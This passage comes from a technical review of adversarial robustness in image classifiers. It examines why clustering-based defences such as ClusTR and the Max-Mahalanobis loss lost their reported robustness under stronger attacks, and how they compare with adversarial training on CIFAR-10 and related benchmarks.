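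- **White-box attacks did better than black-box attacks.** The black-box attack used adversarial images built for a different network, a VGG-19, and left 76.4%. Images made for one network often fail on another, so this was an easy comparison to pass. Even Square Attack, a much more demanding black-box test, left 33.9% in Croce and Hein's evaluation, so the network would still have passed.
- **Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.** A weak attack can also succeed if the budget is large enough, so this doesn't show that the attack was strong at 8/255.

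These checks can reveal gradients that are nearly useless, but here the gradients were good enough for PGD to make progress. The search still stopped long before finding most of the adversarial examples.

The comparison with adversarial training also gave reason to try a longer attack. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.04, the network trained without adversarial examples kept 56.3% accuracy, while Mustafa and colleagues list 47.4% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Under PGD, which takes more steps, the order reversed at a budget of 0.02, with 39.3% against 48.5%. Tests with AutoAttack later confirmed that the adversarially trained network was far more robust.

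### Radial-basis mapping

Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, changed the network's layers instead of its loss. They added blocks that compare the features f inside a layer with a set of learned centres c_k:

$$\phi_k = \exp\!\big(-\beta_k\,(f-c_k)^\top \Psi^{-1}(f-c_k)\big)$$

The response φ_k is 1 when the features lie exactly on the centre and falls towards 0 as they move away. The learned number β_k sets how quickly it falls, and the learned matrix Ψ can weight distance more heavily in some directions than in others. Each block computes weighted sums of these responses and appends them to the layer's ordinary output as extra channels.

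The defence relies on the response being almost flat far from a centre, so a small change to the features barely affects it. But a flat response also has a very small gradient, which can keep an attack from finding a useful direction. The layer's output also includes the original features, so a perturbation can still reach the final scores through them.

This defence uses clustering in a looser sense than the others. Its centres do not belong to particular classes, and the whole network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, so no loss pulls the features of a class together. The clusters still became tighter, with the silhouette score on MNIST rising from 0.26 to 0.43. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster.

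Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested the network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. A ten-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, reduced accuracy to 64.25%. Without the new blocks, the same network's accuracy fell below 1%. They also ran PGD for 40 steps with a smaller budget of 0.1, which reduced accuracy to 81.6%.

Croce and Hein retrained the defence from its released code, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 98.86% to 0.00%. The originally reported robust accuracy came from a different training run, but chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points. At the same perturbation budget, an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 88.5% accuracy.

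The original attack ran a short search with a poor objective. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD on the cross-entropy left about 20% accuracy. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to 0.00% at every step size Croce and Hein tried.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had also used SPSA, which left accuracy at 70.9%. They took this as evidence that masked gradients did not explain the result. But Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, reduced accuracy to 0.00% by itself, so SPSA's failure was weak evidence for that conclusion.

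The original work also covered medical images, which Croce and Hein did not re-test. On 200 chest X-rays, the defended network's accuracy was 74% on clean images and 65% under a five-step ℓ∞ attack that reduced the undefended network to 0%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also reported gains in outlining skin lesions. The MNIST experiment does not refute these results, but a five-step attack is an even weaker test than the one that failed there.

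### How much the choice of attack matters

An evaluator can check whether an attack is failing without knowing why. Croce and Hein ran seven search procedures on each network: PGD with three step sizes, the same three with momentum, and APGD. They ran each procedure with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, for a total of 21 attacks with the same number of steps and restarts.

Across the 21 attacks, accuracy ranged only from 44.6% to 48.1% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but from 4.4% to 22.2% for prototype conformity loss, from 0% to 23.8% for radial-basis mapping, and from under 1% to 86.2% for the Max-Mahalanobis loss. When reasonable attacks give such different results, the evaluator should rely on the lowest one and suspect that even it is too high.

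Agreement between attacks is less informative, because they can all fail for the same reason. Square Attack alone left accuracy at 35.8% on the Max-Mahalanobis network and 33.9% on the prototype network, close to the published 31.4% and 32.3%. An evaluator who used it as an independent check could have concluded that the published figures were correct, although the true values were close to zero.

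These results refute only three particular defences, and neither group of researchers tested ClusTR, the method from Alfarra and colleagues. But the re-tests show that robustness reported under a short or badly aimed PGD attack is poor evidence that clustering works.

### Reading the class from the middle layers

A newer method uses the clusters that ordinary training already produces. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, started from the observation that an attacked image's features tend to drift from the right class to a wrong one as they pass through the network. The middle layers might therefore still hold evidence of the right class. The method works as follows:

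1. Train a network normally. At each residual block (a small group of layers), average the features of every class and scale each average to length 1.
2. For a new image, measure the cosine between its feature and each class average at every block. The sequence of features through the network is the image's feature path.
3. Combine the cosines across blocks into one similarity score per class. If the highest score is below 0.6855, treat the image as adversarial.
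4. Let the network classify the remaining images as usual. For a suspected adversarial image, take a vote among layers 2, 3 and 4, each of which votes for the class with the most similar average.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with this method reached 82.77% clean accuracy and 44.17% on adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255. Without the method, the same network reached 92.03% and 4.91%, while adversarial training gave 77.64% and 52.94%. A standard ResNet-18 with feature paths reached 80.01% and 46.1%. Sun and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that earlier work had missed.

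The attack they used does not support so strong a conclusion. They ran 20 steps of AutoPGD to raise the cross-entropy of the network's ordinary output. The final prediction also depends on the similarity threshold and the vote, but the attack's objective included neither. It did not reward disturbing the middle layers more than was needed to change the last one. The 44.17% therefore measures robustness against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

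An attacker who does know could target the middle layers directly. Tramèr and colleagues describe a suitable technique called a feature adversary. The attacker picks a real image of another class, such as a truck, and perturbs the frog image until its features at some inner layer match the truck's. The later layers compute their outputs from that layer, so if the match is close, they respond as they would to a truck, and the frog image's path from there onwards would look normal for a truck. This technique succeeded 99% of the time against a different CIFAR-10 defence, which combined a classifier with a detector.

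The same attack might be less effective against feature paths. At an early layer, a small change in the pixels has passed through fewer layers that could amplify it, so matching a truck's features there may take a larger perturbation than matching them near the output. An experiment would be needed to find out how much of the 44.17% would remain.

Sun and colleagues' tuning is another reason for caution. They set the similarity threshold to separate clean from adversarial examples, and they chose the voting layers by their accuracy on adversarial examples. The complete defence therefore depends on an attack, even though training uses only clean images. They also generated their adversarial examples from the test set, so they appear to have tuned and scored the defence on the same images.

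The attack was not especially strong, since it left even the undefended network with 4.91% accuracy. Mustafa and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.01% accuracy with only ten PGD steps and a slightly smaller perturbation budget, although the two networks had different architectures.

The experiment shows that an attack on the output can leave traces of the true class in the middle layers. The threshold detected 80.28% of the adversarial examples on the ResNet-20 and a similar share on the ResNet-18. This could help detect attacks that target only the output, but it does not establish white-box robustness.

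| Defence | Dataset and budget | Published robust accuracy | Accuracy in re-test | Main weakness of the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, 32 layers | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 24.8% | Under 0.5%, targeting each wrong centre | Pushed features away from their own centre, not towards a wrong one |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, 110 layers | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.4% | 0.00%, AutoAttack | Same objective |
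| Prototype conformity loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.32% | 0.28%, AutoAttack | Ten small steps |
| Radial-basis mapping | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25% | 0.00%, AutoAttack | Ten steps and a poor objective |
| Feature paths, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.17% | – | Ignored the threshold and the vote |

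## How strong is the evidence for ClusTR?

ClusTR fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network with Magnet loss on clean images. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, who developed it, published the first results in *ClusTR* (2020) and presented a peer-reviewed version, *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2021. Neither of the groups that broke the earlier clustering defences tested ClusTR. As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent test and no published result under AutoAttack.

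The most closely related evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, whose clustering penalty raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.31 points. That result has little bearing on ClusTR, which trains only on clean images.

### The published results

Alfarra and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house-number digits. They attacked each test image with PGD at ε = 8/255, from ten random starting points, for either 20 or 100 steps. The attack raised the cross-entropy of ClusTR's soft nearest-centre probabilities. With steps of 2/255, a 100-step search can change direction many times, so this attack was long enough, unlike the one on prototype conformity loss.

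| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD | SVHN clean | SVHN, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 0.00% | 98.38% | 0.00% |
| Magnet loss from scratch | 83.14% | 22.54% | 91.95% | 38.59% |
| ClusTR | 87.34% | 47.76% | 94.28% | 50.77% |
| Free adversarial training | 85.96% | 46.19% | 86.98% | 46.06% |
| Adversarial training after pre-training | 87.30% | 57.20% | 85.12% | 46.72% |
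| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 91.63% | 55.28% |

The pre-trained network first learned from ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, so it had extra data. In the table, only magnet loss from scratch, ClusTR and ordinary training use no adversarial examples.

Alfarra and colleagues took the rise from 0% to over 20% with Magnet loss as evidence for their theory that a clustering loss enlarges the certified radius. The theory explains the next row less well. ClusTR and Magnet loss from scratch use the same architecture and finish training with the same loss, yet the warm start more than doubles accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The warm start may produce a network that stretches distances less, or one whose gradients are harder for PGD to follow. Results from cross-entropy PGD can't show which explanation is right, and plain ClusTR has no results for any other attack.

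### Which adversarially trained networks ClusTR beat

According to the abstract of the 2020 version, ClusTR outperforms adversarially trained networks by up to 4% under strong PGD attacks. This claim is based on a comparison with free adversarial training. ClusTR leads by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points on SVHN under 20-step PGD, and by 1.6 and 4.7 points under 100-step PGD. It also beats the pre-trained network by about 4 points on SVHN, but trails it by more than 9 points on CIFAR-10.

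The claim does not hold against TRADES, which is 8.7 points ahead of ClusTR on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 points ahead on SVHN under 100-step PGD. ClusTR has about 2.5 points higher clean accuracy on both datasets, but if all these figures are taken at face value, TRADES is the better choice for robustness.

The baselines probably weren't all ResNet18 networks. The pre-trained baseline in the CIFAR-100 comparison has 59.23% clean accuracy. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists a pre-trained WRN-28-10, a much wider and deeper architecture, with the same clean accuracy. If they are the same network, the comparison mixes differences in training with differences in size. That would make ClusTR's results more impressive, if they are correct.

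ClusTR has no speed advantage over free adversarial training either, though it is much faster than TRADES. On SVHN, using one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, free adversarial training took 25 minutes, ClusTR took 52 and TRADES took 763.

### Adding a one-step adversary

The most striking results belong to a hybrid, ClusTR+QTRADES, which is not adversary-free. QTRADES stands for a quick version of TRADES. It adds random noise to the image, takes a single PGD step that moves the network's prediction away from its prediction for the clean image, and penalises the difference that remains:

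$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{Magnet}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(p(f(x_{\text{adv}})),\, p(f(x))\big)$$

Here p(f(x)) is the vector of class probabilities and λ is the penalty weight, set to 8 on CIFAR-10. Under 100-step PGD, the hybrid's accuracy was 74.04% on CIFAR-10, 84.75% on SVHN and 52.40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 57.20%, 55.28% and 33.91% for the best competitor on each dataset.

The hybrid's results are odd given how its two components performed separately. On CIFAR-10, QTRADES alone reached 81.1% clean accuracy and 43.4% under attack, and ClusTR alone reached 87.3% and 47.8%. Together they reached 91.0% and 74.0%. In the original TRADES experiments, Zhang and colleagues had to give up clean accuracy to gain robustness, but adding the QTRADES robustness penalty to ClusTR raised clean accuracy by almost 4 points and robust accuracy by 26.

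That could be a real discovery, but the record of similar defences is discouraging. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* includes a ResNet-18 defence, listed only as "Regularization", with 90.84% clean accuracy and a published robust accuracy of 77.68%, both close to the hybrid's figures. Its robust accuracy fell to 52.77% under the PGD attack in that comparison and to 1.35% under AutoAttack. Three defences with larger networks and clean accuracies of 90% to 92% did better, but AutoAttack still reduced their robust accuracy from the published 57% to 69% down to 34% to 37%.

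Those defences work differently from ClusTR, so this is only an analogy. But it shows that a ResNet-18 can keep over half its accuracy under PGD, slightly more than plain ClusTR does, and still have almost no robustness.

### The attack on the Magnet loss

Alfarra and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that replaced cross-entropy in PGD with the Magnet loss, again with 100 steps and ten restarts. The hybrid's accuracy fell from 74.04% to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.75% to 78.79% on SVHN. They considered the drop marginal because tailored attacks had reduced other defences' accuracy to nearly zero.

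They report this attack only for the hybrid. The introduction to the 2020 version describes adaptive attacks on "ClusTR-trained" networks, which a reader could easily take to include plain ClusTR. The hybrid dropped by 7.5 points, and a drop of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 would erase plain ClusTR's lead over free adversarial training if the latter's figure stayed the same.

It is strange that changing the loss made so much difference. Suppose each class has one cluster. Write A for the exponential term of the true class, e^(−‖z−μ‖²/2σ²), and B for the sum of the corresponding terms of the wrong classes. The two objectives are then

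$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log\!\Big(1+\frac{B}{A}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{Magnet}} = \Big\{\alpha + \log\frac{B}{A}\Big\}_+$$

Both losses depend on the image only through B/A. Wherever the hinge in the Magnet loss is active (the expression in braces is positive), their gradients point in the same direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so both attacks should take identical steps. But ClusTR has two clusters per class, and cross-entropy adds up both of the true class's terms while Magnet loss uses only the nearer centre, so the steps can differ a little. If anything, this should favour cross-entropy, which matches the rule the network uses to classify.

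The hinge can only make the Magnet attack weaker. Once B/A is below e^(−α), the Magnet loss and its gradient are zero, and training pushes images into this region. If the attack code kept the hinge, PGD could not move any image that stayed in this region after the random noise, and the evaluator would count that image as robust without having attacked it. In that case 66.52% could be far too high, and removing the hinge would be a one-line fix.

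If the attack code dropped the hinge, that makes the 66.52% more credible and the cross-entropy results less so. In that case, two attacks that should have taken nearly the same steps gave results that differed by about 750 test images on CIFAR-10. The second cluster might explain the gap. If it doesn't, something interfered with the cross-entropy attack, such as rounding errors on very confident predictions. The 47.76% for plain ClusTR came from the same attack, so it would be less credible too.

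Tramèr and colleagues investigated a similar discrepancy in a different defence, where PGD did better with the margin loss than with cross-entropy. They traced it to attack code that did not take the sign of the gradient. Without the sign, the size of the gradient matters, and for cross-entropy it can vary by several orders of magnitude. The discrepancy in the ClusTR results may have another cause, but it deserves similar investigation.

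### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the hybrid with other budgets, using 100-step PGD on cross-entropy:

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.03% | 95.06% | 69.25% |
| 2/255 | 81.54% | 87.47% | 59.77% |
| 8/255 | 74.04% | 84.75% | 52.40% |
| 16/255 | 57.05% | 80.00% | 33.25% |
| 25.5/255 (0.1) | 34.98% | 71.45% | 17.65% |

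They took the table to mean that the hybrid's robustness isn't tied to one budget. But the SVHN column is hard to believe. The hybrid keeps 71.45% accuracy at ε = 0.1, while TRADES keeps 55.28% at less than a third of that budget. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can darken the bright parts of an image by about 25 levels and brighten the dark parts by as much. This is enough to completely erase a digit that differs from its background by no more than 51 levels in each colour, and any classifier would then have to guess. Counting the SVHN test images with such low contrast would give a rough upper limit on robust accuracy without running any attack, and if that limit were below 71%, the hybrid's figure would have to be wrong.

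The shape of the decline is suspicious too. On SVHN, accuracy falls 7.6 points over the first two levels of budget, or 3.8 points per level, but only 2.7 points over the next six, less than half a point per level. The decline also slows on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though less sharply. You'd expect this if PGD needed only a small budget to fool the model on images whose gradients it could use, and got stuck on most of the others.

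An innocent explanation is that a clustering loss might divide test images into a small group that never joined the right cluster and a large group deep inside it. Attacks would succeed on the first group at once but take longer to succeed on the second. Attacks that don't depend on the same gradients would show which explanation is right.

On SVHN, increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered plain ClusTR's accuracy only from 50.78% to 50.77%, or about three images out of some 26,000, whereas TRADES lost 2.2 points and Magnet loss trained from scratch lost 2.1. Accuracy can level off either because the attack has found the worst perturbation or because it has no gradient to follow. Pang and colleagues saw accuracy level off in the same way for their defence, which Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

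The choice of settings may have added to the problem. Alfarra and colleagues used a grid search to set α, the safety margin in the Magnet loss, to 12.5 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for plain ClusTR on SVHN. If they scored the candidates by accuracy under PGD, the search would have favoured any value that made PGD fail, even if it only masked the gradient.

### Reasons to think some of the robustness is real

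Cross-entropy attacks get a usable gradient from ClusTR, unlike from the Max-Mahalanobis network. The Max-Mahalanobis centres put a gap of about 222 between the top score and the rest, so the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. ClusTR's magnet loss stops pushing an image once its score leads by 12.5. At that point the gradient is tiny but still has the correct signs, which are all PGD needs.

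How reassuring this is depends on the gaps in the trained network, which Alfarra and colleagues do not report. During training, the hinge sets a minimum gap of 12.5 but no maximum. An image's gap can exceed 12.5 because training on neighbouring images also widens it, or because σ² shrinks as the clusters tighten. The gradient vanishes completely only at a gap of about 104, more than eight times the minimum. However, rounding can begin to distort the gradient at about 17, not far above the minimum, depending on how the code calculates the probabilities.

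The adaptive attack result also supports ClusTR, but less than it first appears to. If the hinge did not block it, the attack had a sensible objective and a long search, and the network still classified two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. However, defences have often survived their own developers' adaptive attacks. Mustafa and colleagues' adaptive attack lowered their network's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, but AutoAttack later reduced it to 0.28%.

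The hybrid also trains against a one-step adversary, which can produce robustness without clustering. Wong and colleagues' one-step training from a random start gave 44.0% accuracy under PGD, and QTRADES alone gave 43.4%. The hybrid may well keep a substantial part of its accuracy under a stronger attack, as long as it has not overfitted to its one-step adversary. But that would be very little evidence that plain ClusTR is robust, because plain ClusTR has no adversarial training.

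The exact decision rule seems to matter little. Alfarra and colleagues varied how many nearby clusters count towards the hybrid's prediction, from all of them down to the single nearest one. Accuracy under 20-step PGD changed by only about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The hybrid still beat every competitor when it used only the nearest cluster, which is the rule their theorem covers. These results rule out a quirk of the soft rule as the explanation for the hybrid's measured robustness, but they rely on the same PGD attack.

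In the final version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept and decline to claim robustness beyond PGD, because "other attacks may be able to find vulnerabilities in our defense". They were more confident in the 2020 introduction, which presents ClusTR as a way to learn robust models without adversaries. The headline gains in that introduction match the tables in the final version, so worse results don't explain the later caution.

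The caution is justified because the 47.76% for plain ClusTR is an upper bound that nobody seems to have tried to lower with a second attack, and the three clustering defences that did face stronger attacks all fell below 1%. ClusTR would most likely drop sharply too. But the gaps between its scores may be much smaller than those in the Max-Mahalanobis network, and nobody has demonstrated an attack that causes such a drop.

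### A test that would settle it

An independent test would be cheap. Alfarra and colleagues trained ClusTR on CIFAR-10 in 83 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. A good test could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the gaps.** Train the network and record, for every test image, how far the true class's score leads the others and whether the gradient is zero. Then divide all the scores by 10 and by 100 and repeat the original PGD attack. A large change in accuracy would mean that the original attack was impaired.
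2. **Attack the distances.** CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes with two centres each. For each of these 18 centres μ_t, use PGD to find an image x′ that minimises

$$\|f(x')-\mu_t\|^2 - \min_j\|f(x')-\mu_{y,j}\|^2$$

where μ_{y,1} and μ_{y,2} are the two centres of the true class. Count the image as correct only if all 18 attempts fail under ClusTR's own soft rule.
3. **Run AutoAttack.** Give it the logarithm of each class's summed exponential terms, calculated in a way that avoids rounding to zero.
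4. **Check the attacks.** Run the binarization test, which plants adversarial examples inside the budget, on the original PGD attack and on the new ones.

The distance attack adapts the one Tramèr and colleagues used on the Max-Mahalanobis network. It also subtracts the distance to the true class's nearer centre, as in Pang and colleagues' difference objective. The attack takes 100 steps per centre, for a total of 1,800 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,000 in the original evaluation, which used ten restarts of 100 steps.

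AutoAttack needs the logarithms of the probabilities because its DLR loss compares differences between scores. With the probabilities themselves, this loss would be almost −1 for every confident prediction. Auto-PGD compares successive loss values to determine when to shorten its steps, and those values would barely differ.

For the binarization test, the evaluator can use the nearest-centre version that Zimmermann and colleagues made for the Max-Mahalanobis network. Its two centres should be far enough apart to reproduce the score gaps of the trained ClusTR network, because those gaps may be weakening the attack. Their extended test for defences that reject suspicious images isn't needed for ClusTR, which accepts every image.

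If the original PGD attack found fewer than 95% of the planted examples, the published 47.76% would deserve little trust, whatever the new attacks showed. If it found at least 95%, the figure would still need to hold up against the distance attack and AutoAttack.

The evaluator should run the same attacks on the warm-start network before its Magnet fine-tuning, and on a network trained with Magnet loss from scratch. That would show how much robustness clustering adds and whether the warm start doubles it. The evaluator should also compare the hybrid with QTRADES alone. If both scored near 40%, the one-step adversary would account for the hybrid's robustness. If plain ClusTR stayed well above the warm-start network under attacks that passed the binarization test, that would be the first good evidence that a clustering loss can make a network robust using only clean images.

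## How does adversarial training compare today, and do clustered features improve it?

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists an independent AutoAttack result for ClusTR on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack is 0.00%, the same as an undefended network's. The listed network has 91.03% clean accuracy, exactly the figure for the ClusTR+QTRADES hybrid, so it is almost certainly that hybrid. The hybrid kept 74.04% accuracy under the PGD attack that Alfarra and colleagues ran. RobustBench gives the architecture as a WideResNet-28-10, but they describe a smaller ResNet18, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

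Plain ClusTR is not on the list, so nobody has directly refuted its 47.76%. But there is now very little reason to believe that figure, since the hybrid at least trained against a one-step attack and plain ClusTR trains against none.

### Adversarial training under AutoAttack

Adversarially trained networks faced the same attacks in 2020 and kept most of their robustness. Croce and Hein measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

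| Training method | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Free adversarial training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| One-step training (Wong and colleagues) | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |

All four lost between 3 and 5 points. Free adversarial training is the baseline that plain ClusTR had appeared to beat by 1.6 points.

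The results of the individual attacks suggest that networks trained against PGD also resist other attacks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left all four networks above 51% accuracy. It was less effective than the gradient-based attacks, as expected when the gradients are informative. By contrast, it had been far more effective than the cross-entropy attack on the Max-Mahalanobis network trained without adversarial examples.

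Training on adversarial examples does not guarantee that a defence is as robust as published, though. Bilateral adversarial training, a fast method that perturbs the labels as well as the images, had a published robust accuracy of 66.9% with 92.8% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 26.9%, 40 points below the published figure. That is still far better than any re-tested clustering defence trained only on clean images.

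### The current records

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench now has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. The number of weights grows with the depth and with the square of the width, so this network has roughly ten times as many as a WideResNet-28-10. Its training also used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real images in the CIFAR-10 training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks this network first.

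Extra images account for much of the progress since 2020. The best network on the list that trained without any, real or synthetic, keeps 58.09% accuracy under attack. A much smaller 18-layer network reached 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 may have a ceiling. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), it grows with the size of the network and the dataset but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too, so the original label is no longer clearly right. The 90% has to be a projection, since the best measured result is 73.71%.

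Robust accuracy has more room to improve on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench record is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy, for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 62.12% for the most robust network in the ranking, with 78.80% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used a larger training run, with a very large vision transformer and DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. It beat the previous ImageNet record of just under 60% by 11.4 points, which puts the new figure at about 71%.

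### What adversarial training costs

These records took a lot of compute, but a developer who wants moderate robustness needs much less. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 191 seconds per epoch on one graphics card, or about 10.6 hours for 200 epochs. ClusTR took 83 minutes on similar hardware, which is nearly eight times as fast.

Adding attack steps slows training less than the number of passes through the network would suggest. A run with seven PGD steps per update makes four times as many passes as a run with one. In Bai and colleagues' timings on a subset of CIFAR-100, it took only 1.9 times as long, presumably because loading data and other fixed work took up much of each epoch.

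One-step training removes most of the computing time that adversarial training adds. Wong and colleagues had already used it to train a network in six minutes, about 14 times faster than ClusTR, although the hardware differed. A network trained by their method keeps 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the method is also effective.

One-step training gives up some robustness. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, measured 48.20% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD. That is 5 points more than the one-step network, which has nearly the same architecture and clean accuracy. An adversary-free method that closed this gap at a similar speed could still be useful, but no clustering loss has come close.

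### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to classify the one-step examples correctly but its accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes within a single epoch.

Here is a simple example. Let t be the share of the budget that an attack has used, moving in a straight line along the gradient's signs. Suppose that the frog score's lead over the best wrong score for some frog image is

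$$m(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2$$

The network is right whenever its lead, m, is positive. At t = 0, m is 1 and falling steeply, so the one-step attack moves all the way to t = 1, where m is 1 again. The training example is as easy as the clean image, and the network learns nothing from it. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget first reaches t = 0.25, where m is −0.125 and the network is wrong.

One-step training rewards the network for creating a dip like this, because bending the loss surface between the image and the edge of the budget is an easy way to lower the loss on the attacked images.

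The two set-ups that failed for Wong and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. An attack that starts from the original image and takes a step of 8/255 puts every pixel value on the edge of the budget. So does an attack with a random start and a step of 16/255, because the step is as wide as the whole allowed range. In the set-up that worked, with a random start and a step of 8/255, about half of the values land inside the budget, so the training examples can expose a dip there.

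A developer can catch the failure by running a short PGD attack on a few images after each epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) addresses the failure by penalising gradients that change direction within the perturbation budget. RobustBench lists its network at 43.93% robust accuracy, slightly above Wong and colleagues' network, but with clean accuracy 3.5 points lower.

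Misleading gradients are a more likely explanation for the ClusTR hybrid's results than catastrophic overfitting, and they would also have weakened the one-step attack used in training. Training against a one-step attack can cause catastrophic overfitting, but an overfitted network normally fails under PGD. The hybrid kept 74% accuracy under PGD, so it probably didn't overfit in this way.

### The price in clean accuracy

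Bunzel compared 184 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. Only two robust networks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

These averages are rough. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. Bunzel describes all the networks as adversarially trained, but some may not be. The full benchmark has 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same number as RobustBench's list of defences, which includes ClusTR and the prototype conformity loss. Many of the robust networks also trained on extra images, while their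 ordinary counterparts often did not, which makes the gap look smaller than it would with equal training data.

The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy. The record holder for robustness on CIFAR-10 has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench. But it needed a much larger network and far more data, and ordinary training with the same resources would probably give even higher clean accuracy. Bunzel puts the best ordinary result on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%.

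High clean accuracy used to be an argument for clustering losses. The 110-layer Max-Mahalanobis network reaches 93.52%, which the record holder now slightly exceeds. Clustering losses still lead among small networks, since an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches only about 84%. But a defence with no robustness should be compared with ordinary training, which reaches 95% on a ResNet-18.

### Adding a clustering term

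Clustering could in principle still help a network that also trains on adversarial examples. A clustering loss can move features further from the boundary between classes, but it doesn't control how much the network amplifies small changes to the image. Adversarial training discourages that amplification.

The first results were mixed. In 2019, Mao and colleagues added a triplet loss to adversarial training. This loss trains the network to place an attacked image's feature closer, by some margin, to the feature of another image in the same class than to that of an image in a different class. The published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.03%, but Croce and Hein measured 47.41% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the triplet network kept its lead of about 3 points. However, the two groups trained their networks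 separately, so other differences in training could account for part of the lead.

Pang and colleagues reported 55.0% robust accuracy for adversarial training with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, 8 points above Mądry and colleagues' figure, but AutoAttack reduced it to 43.48%, slightly below theirs. Accuracy was 57.07% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 43.50% under the targeted DLR attack. These two attacks differ by only half a point on Mądry and colleagues' network, so the fixed centres were still impairing cross-entropy attacks. Without adversarial examples, the same loss gave 0.00% robust accuracy, so nearly all of the robustness came from the adversarial examples. The loss may have added something, since this 32-layer network is much smaller than Mądry and colleagues', but Croce and Hein did not test an equally small network without it.

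### Two checkpoints, two gains

Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same ResNet-18 with and without their penalty. The penalty pulls the network's scores for the four vehicle classes towards one value and its scores for the six animal classes towards another.

The gain of 1.31 points under AutoAttack comes from the last epoch, where the penalty raised accuracy from 41.90% to 43.21%. But adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training, so developers usually keep the best version. For that version, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.58% to only 47.21%, a gain of 0.63 points. The gain under 20-step PGD was 2.42 points, so testing with PGD alone would have overestimated the benefit almost fourfold.

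The penalty adds only about 1% to the time per epoch. Clean accuracy also rose by 1.2 points. The method requires specifying which classes belong together, and Bai and colleagues get this from a network that is already robust. On CIFAR-10, a person could supply the two groups instead.

### Tighter clusters, similar robustness

Adv-DPNP, by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, goes further in reshaping the features. It gives each class one learned prototype, which also serves as the class's weights in the final layer. The loss pulls both clean and attacked features towards their class's prototype and pushes each prototype away from the nearest other one. A term like the one in TRADES keeps the predictions for clean and attacked images similar. Only clean images update the prototypes, to keep attacks from displacing them.

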